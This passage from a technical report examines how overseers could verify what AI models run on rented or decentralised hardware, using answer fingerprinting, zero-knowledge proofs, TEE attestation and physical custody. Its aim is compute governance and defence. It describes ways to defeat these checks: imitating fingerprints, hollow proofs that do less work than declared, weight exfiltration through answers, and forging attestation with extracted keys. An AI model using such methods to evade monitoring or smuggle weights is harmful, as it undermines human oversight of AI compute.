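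The method only partly recovers model families. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. Sorting all the models by distance produced groups that barely matched the real families. A model that Deep Cogito had trained from DeepSeek V3 was closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Nemotron Super, derived from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, presumably because Nvidia had trained it heavily afterwards.

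Answers from Palmyra X5, the flagship model that Writer markets as its own, were as close to those of an openly available Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. An overseer might look for a similar match. Bruckner presents such findings as statistical and accuses no one of fraud.

Bruckner argues that a provider who could imitate a model's answers to any everyday question would in effect be running that model. However, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that weaker models can imitate stronger models' fingerprints well enough to defeat checks that use identifying questions, writing-style classifiers or statistical comparisons like Gao and colleagues'.

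### Looking for a restricted model

An overseer can use these methods to confirm that a provider is running the model it declared, or to search public endpoints for a known model under another name. Both uses require a reference to compare answers against. A company whose weights have leaked can supply one, but the overseer would have none for a forbidden model trained in secret. At best, the overseer could learn that the model's answers match no model on file, which is also true of any new, permitted model.

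A search would also raise many false alarms. Suppose ten endpoints out of 10,000 serve a restricted model. At Bruckner's error rate of 7.3 per cent, the overseer would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 730 others. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the ten.

Fine-tuned copies are also a difficulty because the customer and the overseer want different things from the test. Gao and colleagues could usually tell a fine-tuned Llama from the original after only 42 small training steps, which suits a customer who paid for the original. But an overseer looking for a restricted model would want a lightly altered copy to count as the same model, and a test for exact equality would class it as different. TOPLOC's weakness at spotting slight fine-tuning might help the overseer, but a provider hiding a restricted model has no reason to supply the codes.

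Where the operator does co-operate, checks on inference can help prevent model theft. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a data centre in which an intruder controls the server that answers users and tries to smuggle out the weights in its answers. They estimate that, for a 30-billion-parameter model, rechecking a random sample of answers would slow the theft at least 200-fold, from about a day to more than 200 days for a terabyte of weights. The estimate assumes a trusted checking server, a tamper-evident log of every request and answer, and no other route for the weights to leave the data centre. A company can arrange much of this in its own data centre, but the overseer of an open network would have to rely on strangers for the log.

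Most importantly, the overseer must be able to reach the model. Outside tests work on endpoints that are open to the public, but a renter on Akash connects directly to the leased machine and need not give anyone else the address. If the eight leased GPUs in the earlier example spent their 12 unexplained days serving a stolen model to a few people, the overseer would have no address to query. These tests also can't be used on a machine that only does training, because it doesn't respond to queries.

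A match does not show which machine answered, because any endpoint can forward requests to other machines. OpenRouter, for example, passed Bruckner's requests to 53 different providers.

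## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly

Every check described so far requires the model's weights, or at least answers from a trusted copy of the model. A cryptographic proof requires neither. In what cryptographers call verifiable computation, the party that runs the program (the prover) sends the result with a file that lets others confirm it without rerunning the program.

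### From a program to equations

The first step is to turn the program into a long list of equations that all hold only if the prover carried out every step correctly. Their numbers belong to a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results never need rounding, and those of p or more wrap around to the start, like hours on a clock. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9.

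The prover runs the program, which gives a value for every unknown in the equations, including the weights and the result of each intermediate step. The prover then publishes a commitment to all these values.

Next, the checker sends random numbers, which both sides use to merge the equations into a few. If any of the original equations is false, the merged ones will almost certainly be false too, because the prover committed to the values before seeing the random numbers. Finally, the prover reveals a few combinations of the committed values, and the checker tests the merged equations on them. In practice, the prover usually gets the random numbers by hashing its commitments, so the checker doesn't have to take part and anyone can check the finished proof later.

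*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties such a system needs. Completeness means an honest prover can always produce an acceptable proof of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false statement. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether declarations are complete, so a proof system can be complete on a network full of undeclared machines.

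### A model with two weights

Suppose a provider's model has two secret weights, w1 and w2, and answers a question (x1, x2) with:

y = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

The weights are 3 and 5, the question is (2, 4) and the answer is 26. The provider wants to prove that the answer is right without revealing the weights. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The provider commits to the two weights, using a type of commitment that can be added and multiplied. Given commitments to two numbers, anyone can work out the commitment to their sum, or to a multiple of either.
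2. The provider picks two random numbers as masks, say 40 and 60, and commits to them as well. It also sends the answer the masks would give if they were weights: 40 × 2 + 60 × 4 = 320, which wraps around to 17.
3. The checker sends a random challenge, say 10.
4. The provider multiplies each weight by the challenge and adds the mask. This gives 40 + 10 × 3 = 70 and 60 + 10 × 5 = 110, which wraps around to 9. It sends 70 and 9.
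5. The checker puts these numbers into the formula and gets 70 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 176, or 75. This should equal the masks' answer plus ten times the claimed answer: 17 + 10 × 26 = 277, which is also 75. The checker then combines the commitments to confirm that 70 and 9 came from the committed weights and masks.

If the provider had claimed the answer was 27, the two sides in the last step would match for only one of the 101 possible challenges. Real systems use much larger fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates a chance of about 1 in 10^31 that a false proof passes.

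The checker learns nothing about the weights from the numbers 70 and 9, because every possible pair of weights has exactly one pair of masks that would produce those numbers. Zero knowledge covers only the proof, so the checker still learns from the model's answer that 2 × w1 + 4 × w2 = 26, and a second answer to a different question could be enough to work out both weights.

### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

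Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which consists of huge numbers of sums like the one above. Checking these sums one by one would take as long as running the model. Freivalds' algorithm checks a claimed product A × B = C faster by choosing a random list of numbers r and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. Proof systems for language models use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole table of numbers to a claim about one number. The checker follows these claims back through the layers from the answer to the prompt.

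The first difficulty is that GPUs round decimal numbers as they go, and Freivalds' two calculations round in different places, so the check would reject correct work. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove the converted version. This changes the model somewhat. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the conversion lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test by at most 1.6 percentage points. A provider would have to serve the converted model to customers, because the proof does not apply to answers from the original.

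Wrapping around can also let a wrong calculation pass. In the small example above, 102 would count as 1. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2^31, small enough for a GPU to handle each number quickly, but a single sum in a large model can reach 2^29. The prover must therefore also show that no sum went past the prime.

Some steps in a model require operations other than sums and products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The prover usually handles these steps with a public table of allowed inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used appears in the table. Liang and colleagues found that softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

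The last difficulty is size. For a text of 16,384 tokens, a proof for Qwen2.5-32B involves about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups, too many to fit in memory. Solberg's software works through the model layer by layer and recalculates values it cannot store.

### Proving what a model answered

The worry about model substitution that led to fingerprinting also led to interest in proofs of inference. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a 2025 system that proved answers from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 25 seconds.

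The best-known earlier system is zkLLM, from 2024. It took 986 seconds to commit to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that at this rate a 2,000-token answer would need 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. That estimate is far too high because it assumes a new commitment and a separate proof for every token. A provider can commit to the weights once and then prove a single pass over the whole finished text.

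*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper also proposes a method that needs much less computation. The provider commits to all the model's activations and reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, but each proof leaves most of the computation unchecked.

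Two systems from November 2026 are much faster than zkLLM. Solberg's Sable proved a 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, which he estimates is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. By Solberg's account, it proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. A computer has checked the mathematical proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, but not the software that implements the protocol.

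The table lists these systems alongside two that prove single training steps.

| System | Year | What it proved | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | One pass through a language model | 13 billion | 803 seconds | About 200 kB |
| Kaizen | 2024 | One training step of an image classifier | 10 million | 882 seconds | 1.6 MB |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One fine-tuning step of a language model | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Not given |
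| Sable | 2026 | A text of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | 2026 | A text of 1,024 tokens | 401 billion | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times in the published systems that report one. These results supersede the 2025 estimate by Arun and colleagues that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

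A slowdown of 41 to 50 times is still a lot for a commercial service, because a provider who proved every answer would spend about 98 per cent of its GPU time on proofs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls such systems early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary serving. But a provider can commit to the model in advance, answer customers at normal speed and prove only the answers an auditor selects. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, an auditor could afford to demand thousands of proofs.

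### Proving how a model was trained

Training is harder to prove because each step also includes a backward pass, which computes corrections to the weights, and an update that applies them. The prover has to cover every step, and a run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

Kaizen, the main early system for proving neural network training, took 882 seconds to prove each step for a classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 78,000 steps, the length of the image classifier runs in the original proof-of-learning tests, would take more than two years. VeriLoRA proves steps of a less compute-intensive kind of training, which leaves the original model fixed and adjusts a small set of added weights. It takes about 250 seconds per step, or about three days for 1,000 steps, so proving a short fine-tuning job is feasible. *SoK*, a survey by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues of training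 shared among several parties, concludes that proofs of training still require heavy computation and rarely scale to modern models.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the trainer prove instead how well a finished model predicts test texts. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't adapt it to the test. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. They estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, adding up times they measured for separate parts of the calculation on made-up numbers. An auditor could use the scheme to test a secret model for skill at a particular task, but the result would not show what data or how much computation went into the model.

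### A plan for frontier training runs

In the most ambitious proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that auditors could verify the largest training runs without proving every operation. They estimate a working prototype would take about three years.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes that commit to the model's design, its starting weights and the data. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes those hashes too. An auditor then picks random steps for the developer to repeat, and a small checking program compares samples of the repeated results with the hashes. The developer proves to the auditor that the program accepted the samples, without revealing the weights or the data. The proof's equations reproduce the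 GPU's own rounding, so the developer does not have to convert the model to whole numbers.

The developer makes all of these commitments, so it could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The plan therefore also relies on a device, controlled by the auditor, that records the traffic between the machines. The security of the whole plan depends on this evidence, which comes from outside the proof.

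Sampling makes the plan affordable. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a result are wrong, 4,605 random samples have at most a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing all the errors. Proving one full training step of Llama 3.1 405B would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, compared with many decades without sampling. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving 10 full steps and making about 10,600 smaller checks over a run of 100,000 steps. This would cost about $326,000, or a third of a per cent of a $100 million training budget.

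The developer would also lose 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget, mostly because the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of fixed ordering on a 7-billion-parameter model, but most of the other figures are estimates. They concede that checking a sample of steps, like other spot checks, would probably miss an isolated false step.

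The most useful feature for a rule on training size is a running total of FLOP. Each proof adds the latest step's FLOP to the total and fails if the total exceeds a limit the developer declared at the start. An overseer could confirm that a declared run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without learning the model's design.

The plan lists 13 unsolved problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three of them critical:

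- Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the decimal arithmetic that GPUs use. If this turns out to be impossible, the whole plan will need redesigning.
- The part of training that compares each token with the others needs software that always gives identical results without slowing down much.
- The auditor needs a reliable way to match the data travelling between machines to the numbers in the model.

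Several other problems are especially serious for open networks. The plan assumes that the auditor can watch every connection between machines, which would be very hard in a run like Pluralis-8B. Verifying training spread across sites with different owners is still an unsolved problem. Each type of GPU rounds numbers differently and currently needs its own hand-written equations. The plan would also have to be extended to cover mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2.

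### A proof covers only its exact statement

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider can give valid proofs for a large declared model with secret weights while doing only the work of a much smaller one. The proofs correctly show that the committed weights produce the answer, but not how much work the provider did or how capable the model is. An overseer therefore could not rely on a proof of inference to show that a provider's GPUs were busy with the declared model.

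The same caution applies when comparing systems that prove inference. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the point where the reply stops. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a complete one. A customer who wanted to be sure of receiving the full answer would therefore need Sable rather than FlashProve's default proof.

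### Proofs and the leased machine

A cryptographic proof is the strongest evidence an overseer can get that a computation was done correctly. It doesn't depend on an honest second provider, a tolerance for rounding or trust in whoever checks it. Zero-knowledge proofs also remove a common reason for refusing inspection, because a company that would never hand over its weights for a repeat run could prove a model's size or test score without revealing them.

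That secrecy makes it harder to recognise a restricted model. When the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment and confirm that a provider served exactly that model. But a commitment, like a hash, identifies only exact copies, and the overseer cannot look for altered copies by comparing weights, because it is not allowed to see them.

A proof also gives no information about the machine. The equations hold wherever the computation ran, and a prover who kept the necessary data can generate the proof later on other hardware. A faster proof system would not help establish exclusivity or the completeness of declarations, because both concern work that no statement covers. It would not explain the 12 unaccounted-for days on the eight leased GPUs.

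Finally, an outside overseer could not construct a proof without the prover's cooperation, because doing so requires the model's weights and intermediate results.

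## Attestation: a processor's signed report of the software it started

Unlike the methods described so far, attestation can show which machine did the work, because it relies on a key built into the hardware. The processor records which software it started and signs the record, and the manufacturer's certificates confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. Processors offer attestation as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), which also hides the work from the machine's owner.

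The protection slows a machine down far less than cryptographic proofs do. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with it on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference slowed by 1 to 3 per cent, but standard software settings could raise that to 30 to 40 per cent. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. They did not measure how long attestation itself takes, and they work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software.

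### A machine its owner cannot read

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor starts them and divides the hardware among them. The hypervisor can normally read everything in their memory, and so can the server's owner, who controls it.

AMD's form of TEE, SEV-SNP, removes this access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small security processor on the main chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data going to memory and decrypts it coming back. It also detects attempts to alter the memory or restore old contents. Intel's equivalent, TDX, works similarly. A virtual machine with this protection is called a confidential virtual machine. The computer's owner can still switch it off and see when it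 pauses and for how long.

Attestation is meant to expose a dishonest owner who starts an ordinary virtual machine and calls it a confidential one, or who changes the software before starting it. Encryption alone would not reassure a renter about either.

### Turning software into one hash

AMD's security processor computes a hash, called the measurement, as it loads the virtual machine. It works through the memory in small blocks called pages, and for each page it calculates:

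new value = hash(old value, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each value feeds into the next, so the final one depends on every byte and on the order of loading. A simplified rule might start from 0 and, for each page, multiply the old value by 7, add the page's number and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. Pages 5, 8 and 3 would then give 5, 43 and 1, while swapping the first two pages would give 8, 61 and 26. The real function produces a 384-bit hash.

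In a typical AMD set-up, the measurement covers the virtual firmware (the first program to run), the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), a small bundle of start-up files, the kernel's settings and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later, including files on disk and programs downloaded from the internet.

Intel divides the record between several registers, small stores inside the TEE. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), one of them holds the measurement of the virtual firmware, which becomes final before the machine starts. Four others begin at zero, and software inside the machine can add entries to them later:

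new register value = hash(old register value, new entry)

These registers could therefore record a renter's program, as long as software already running in the machine hashes the program before starting it. The usual scheme leaves the fourth register free.

A measurement identifies software without describing what it does. Asad and colleagues point out that a system with a hidden back door still has a valid measurement. A checker therefore has to know beforehand which values belong to acceptable software. The checker can work out the expected value from published source code only if compiling the code produces exactly the same file every time. Even a date stamped into the program would change the value.

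### The key in the chip

AMD burns secrets into each processor during manufacture. The security processor derives its signing key from these secrets and the versions of the chip's firmware, so every chip has a different key and a firmware update changes it. AMD signs a certificate for this key with an intermediate key, which AMD's root key has signed. A checker who holds a trusted copy of the root certificate can verify the chain of signatures from the root key to the chip's key.

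A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. The checker must also compare the measurement with the expected value and confirm that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough. The software inside the virtual machine can fill 64 bytes of the report with its own data. A checker can send a random number, called a nonce, and require it to appear there, which rules out an old report. The software can also put the hash of a longer document there, so that the signature covers that document too.

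Intel processors add a step by first producing a report that can be checked only on the same machine. An Intel program called the quoting enclave then checks this report and issues a signed version that outsiders can check. The certificates behind that signature lead back to Intel, as *Proof of Cloud* describes.

An AMD report normally contains a number unique to the processor, so an overseer who collected reports could count each processor once, however many public keys its owner had registered. But AMD offers enrolled cloud companies a different signing key that does not reveal which chip produced a report. Intel's reports also carry an identifier for each processor, according to the online essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

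Attestation depends on the signing keys staying secret. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. A patch has fixed the flaw that the attack started from. Physical attacks on the keys are a separate problem, and a serious one when a stranger owns the machine.

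### Adding the GPU

Nvidia introduced its confidential computing mode with the H100 generation of chips. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU and the virtual machine establish encryption keys, and a firewall in the GPU blocks the computer's owner from the protected part of the GPU's memory.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how the GPU attests. Each GPU has its own key from the factory and a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia. Its report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The checker downloads files of approved values from Nvidia and compares the hashes with them. A match shows that the GPU is genuine and in the expected state, but gives no information about the model it is about to run.

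*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Outsiders still cannot fully inspect the design because Nvidia keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the parts work together by intercepting traffic and reading patents. On the H100, they found that some control information passed between the processor and GPU unencrypted. A hostile owner could use it to track the commands being sent, and perhaps to change their order. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia.

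### Targon's design from start to finish

Targon combines these pieces for use on machines whose owners are anonymous. Patidar and colleagues, who work at Intel and at Manifold Labs, the company behind Targon, describe a system already in commercial use.

1. **Preparing the disk.** A provider with suitable hardware asks Targon for a confidential virtual machine. Targon copies a standard Ubuntu Linux system, adds its own software and encrypts the copy with a new random key. It calculates the measurement that the machine should have when it starts, and stores this value with the disk key on a key server. The provider downloads the encrypted disk, a launch script and the virtual firmware.
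2. **Starting up.** Before the operating system has fully loaded, a small program in the start-up files requests a signed report from the Intel processor and sends it to the key server. The server passes it to Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks such reports. If the report is genuine and the measurement matches, the server releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. Otherwise the disk stays encrypted and the launch stops.
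3. **Fixing the address.** After the first success, the key server records the internet address that the request came from and accepts later requests only from there. This makes it harder to copy the disk and start it elsewhere. A provider whose address changes loses the virtual machine for good and has to ask for a new one.
4. **Repeating the check.** About every 72 minutes, one of the network's validators sends a nonce. The virtual machine collects a signed report from its GPUs, adds a description of the hardware and places both in the free space of a new Intel report. One signature then covers the main processor and the GPUs together. The validator forwards the result to the key server, which consults Intel again and checks the measurement and the GPU report.
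5. **Receiving work.** A machine that passes joins a private encrypted network, where Targon's scheduler can assign it rentals and other jobs. A machine that fails goes offline at once, and the scheduler moves its jobs elsewhere.

The providers are anonymous, but the checking is quite centralised:

| Task | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Building the disk and setting the expected measurement | Targon |
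| Measuring and signing | Intel's processor and Nvidia's GPUs |
| Checking the signature on the Intel report | Intel Trust Authority |
| Sending the nonce and forwarding the answer | Validators |
| Comparing measurements, releasing the disk key, declaring a machine fit for work | Targon's key server |

Validators cannot query Intel's service because they have no access keys for it, so they depend on Targon's server for the verdict. Patidar and colleagues list what a user must trust, including Intel's and Nvidia's technology, and what a user need not trust, including providers, validators and the network. Neither list includes Targon's own servers, although the company creates every disk key and decides which measurements count as correct. A way for users to verify a machine independently is future work.

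An overseer would face the same dependence on Targon. But although the network's providers are anonymous, a company at its centre knows which attested machines are online, what hardware they report and which internet address each one uses. The overseer could question that company, which is more than a marketplace like Akash offers.

### What the measurement covers

In Targon's design, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the start-up files. The rest of the Ubuntu system is on the encrypted disk, which the provider cannot read or modify. The renter's programs arrive after the measurement has been made.

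If the eight leased GPUs in the earlier example belonged to a Targon machine, a check every 72 minutes would produce 20 reports a day, or 600 over the 30-day lease. Each report would show that genuine hardware was still running in confidential mode and had started from Targon's software. The nonce shows that a report is new, but the measurement describes how the machine started, so all 600 reports would contain the same measurement whatever the renter did in the 12 unexplained days.

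The reports do narrow down what the provider could be doing. While a GPU is working for a confidential virtual machine, it refuses commands from outside, so the provider should not be able to secretly run their own jobs on it. This only partly solves the problem of exclusivity, because the renter can still run anything.

### Tying one program to its output

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system designed to attest what a machine does after it has started. It is meant to assure a customer that an answer came from the requested model and that the provider did not send the question to a smaller one. It also guards against an attacker who exploits a bug to change the answer while the program is running.

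EVOLVE loads a fixed set of models into a confidential virtual machine, each in its own section of memory, and includes all of them in the measurement. Beforehand, a modified compiler rewrites the software to call a monitor before nearly every instruction that writes to memory, and before jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. The monitor is in the virtual firmware, which the processor has also measured.

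A customer sends a question, a choice of model and a nonce. The monitor allows only the chosen model to write the answer, and it keeps four flags. Two record that the model started and finished. The other two begin at 1 and drop to 0 if any code writes or jumps where it should not. The monitor then puts the question, the answer, the flags and the nonce into the free space of the Intel report, and the hardware signs the report. The customer accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1.

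Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE with small classifiers on an Intel server. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. In the worst case they took 3.73 times as long, but no request slowed by more than two milliseconds. The slowdown depends on how often a program writes to memory, since each monitored write adds about half a microsecond. The researchers also proved mathematically that the monitor's basic checks behave as specified, but did not verify the whole monitor.

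EVOLVE cannot yet handle language models. The largest model in the tests took up 29 megabytes, about one five-thousandth the size of Covenant-72B's weights. EVOLVE runs programs directly on the virtual firmware, without the full operating system that Nvidia's drivers need. The monitor also cannot observe what a GPU writes to its own memory.

A version of EVOLVE that worked on GPUs would give an overseer much better evidence than Targon's reports do, because the measurement would include the models. But each EVOLVE report covers a single request and goes to the person who made that request. Someone who had used a restricted model would have no reason to pass the report on.

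### Hidden from the owner, hidden from the overseer

A TEE works by preventing other people from seeing inside the machine. Gu and colleagues scanned about four million positions in the H100's control registers from the owner's side. About 8 per cent returned a nonzero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02 per cent in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling tools, which engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, also stop tracing its work in confidential mode. Nvidia disables them because a profiler could leak protected data. Even a co-operative provider could therefore tell an overseer little about what the machine is doing.

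*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that customers could also use the same hardware to prove particular facts about a workload to a cloud company or a regulator without handing over code or data. The customer decides what to reveal and to whom, so this suits customers who want to show that they comply.

Baker and colleagues describe a version that leaves less to the customer. The processors in a declared cluster would start only approved system software. Whoever loaded an AI job would have to state whether it was training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data would be. The system software would log this and certify the log. A verifier could later test the log inside a TEE and receive only a few bits, such as pass or fail, which would protect the owner's secrets.

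Both sides can get what they want from such a scheme because they agree on the permitted software in advance. Hashes work well for checking software against a permitted list because any altered program no longer matches. The same sensitivity to small changes is a weakness when searching for a forbidden model. On AMD's processors, a customer can sign the expected measurement before launch, and the security processor stops the launch if the actual measurement differs. A checker can then keep a list of approved signers instead of every approved measurement.

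The list of approved measurements must also cover the programs that run on the operating system, though. Targon in effect has a list, because its key server accepts only measurements that Targon has recorded, but the entries describe a general-purpose Linux system on which a renter can run any program. Similarly, approving a program that downloads its weights after it starts would not establish which weights it uses, unless something also measures the weights.

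An overseer must also be able to find out what each entry stands for. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) show in *Dstack* how a network can allow this. Dstack, a system from the company Phala, derives each application's encryption keys from its code and settings. A public program on a blockchain governs updates and leaves a permanent record of changes. For its own key server, Phala publishes the source code, a build process that anyone can repeat and the hashes of the approved versions, so anyone can check that the measured program matches the published code. The blockchain record helps an overseer only where application developers are equally open, and it does not stop them from approving a restricted model.

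Fixing the software in advance is easiest for a service that offers a few known models. Training is harder because the weights change at every step, so nobody can list them beforehand. The overseer would have to approve the training program and rely on it to log the data and the amount of computation accurately. General rental is hardest because renters pay to run whatever they like, and a strict list of approved programs would take away most of what they pay for.

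Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises policy proposals for invoking TEEs without asking whether anyone can build the mechanism, at what cost and against which adversaries. Targon shows that the basic mechanism works on strangers' computers, but its design requires recent Intel server processors and data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200, which excludes the consumer GPUs common in volunteer runs. Owners of suitable hardware can also leave confidential mode off and rent out the machine on another network.

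## Custody: why a valid attestation does not show who holds the machine

Custody means who physically holds a machine and whether it is secure against tampering. The key that signs an attestation report sits inside a processor in a building that somebody controls, but an ordinary report contains no evidence of the machine's custody.

### Three separate guarantees

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey essay from June 2026, distinguishes three things that discussions of TEEs often conflate: isolation from the owner, measurement of the software, and custody. Chip makers supply isolation and measurement but not custody. Before 2025, one could argue that a valid report also implied good custody, because nobody had shown a cheap way to impersonate a server processor.

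Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines start from. As the essay points out, anyone with a suitable Intel server could run the same firmware in a basement, and the resulting report would look exactly like one from a Google data centre. The isolation and the measurement would both be genuine, but a customer who concluded that Google was guarding the machine would be wrong.

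*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) distinguishes the party that owns the hardware, the party that manages the software around the virtual machine, and the party that runs the virtual machine. In a conventional cloud, these are usually one company, or companies bound by enforceable contracts, so it matters less that an attestation does not show who holds the machine. On a permissionless network, they may be pseudonymous strangers with no reason to trust each other.

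Physical security differs as much as the contracts do. An attacker would have to get past armed guards, biometric locks and cameras to tamper with a server at Google, but an anonymous provider with a server at home can open the case at any time without anyone else knowing.

### What WireTap and TEE.fail broke

In the autumn of 2025, two research projects showed that someone with physical access can defeat the protection cheaply. WireTap attacked SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail, by some of the same researchers, extended the result to newer processors and to TDX, the type that Targon uses.

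| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Processors | Intel's third-generation Xeon | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 EPYC |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time needed | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Main result | Forged SGX reports that passed Intel's checking software | Forged SGX and TDX reports that passed as fully up to date |

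*Poster*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues of the TEE.fail team, reports that earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the machine's owner already has.

With a key taken from a genuine Intel processor, TEE.fail could sign a report stating anything. One forged report with meaningless measurements still received "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust rating. TEE.fail also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the work outside any TEE.

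The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, so the machine failed to keep its contents secret, but they did not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

For an overseer, forged reports are the more serious problem. Over the 30-day lease in the earlier example, a confidential machine would send 600 reports, and if the provider held an extracted key, none would be evidence of what the machine had started. Counting machines would also be less reliable. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the chip maker's certificate ties an extracted key to the processor it came from. Reports forged with that key would therefore all carry that processor's number, and an overseer would count one machine however many computers were involved.

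Even with a genuine attestation report, a customer may not be able to tell whether they have reached the attested machine or a relay. Researchers found this flaw in 2026 in several systems that attach attestation to a network connection, and NIST recorded it in *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*.

### One bad custodian can be enough

The damage one dishonest provider can do depends on what the network uses TEEs for. Secret, a network that runs programs on confidential data, gives all its validators the same master key and relies on TEEs to keep it hidden. The WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged report and received its secret seed. Chuang and colleagues later found that access to one node was enough to obtain the master key.

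The June 2026 essay concludes from such cases that adding providers makes a network less safe if they all hold the same secret, since one dishonest provider is enough to leak it. More providers do make the network safer when several run the same job and someone compares the results, because one honest provider is then enough to reveal a false answer.

Suppose each of ten providers has an independent 5 per cent chance of being dishonest. The chance that all ten are dishonest is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The chance that at least one is dishonest is:

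1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

With 50 providers it is 92 per cent. A network that admits home providers to increase its number of providers therefore needs good custody most when it gives them all the same confidential model.

### The chip makers' answer

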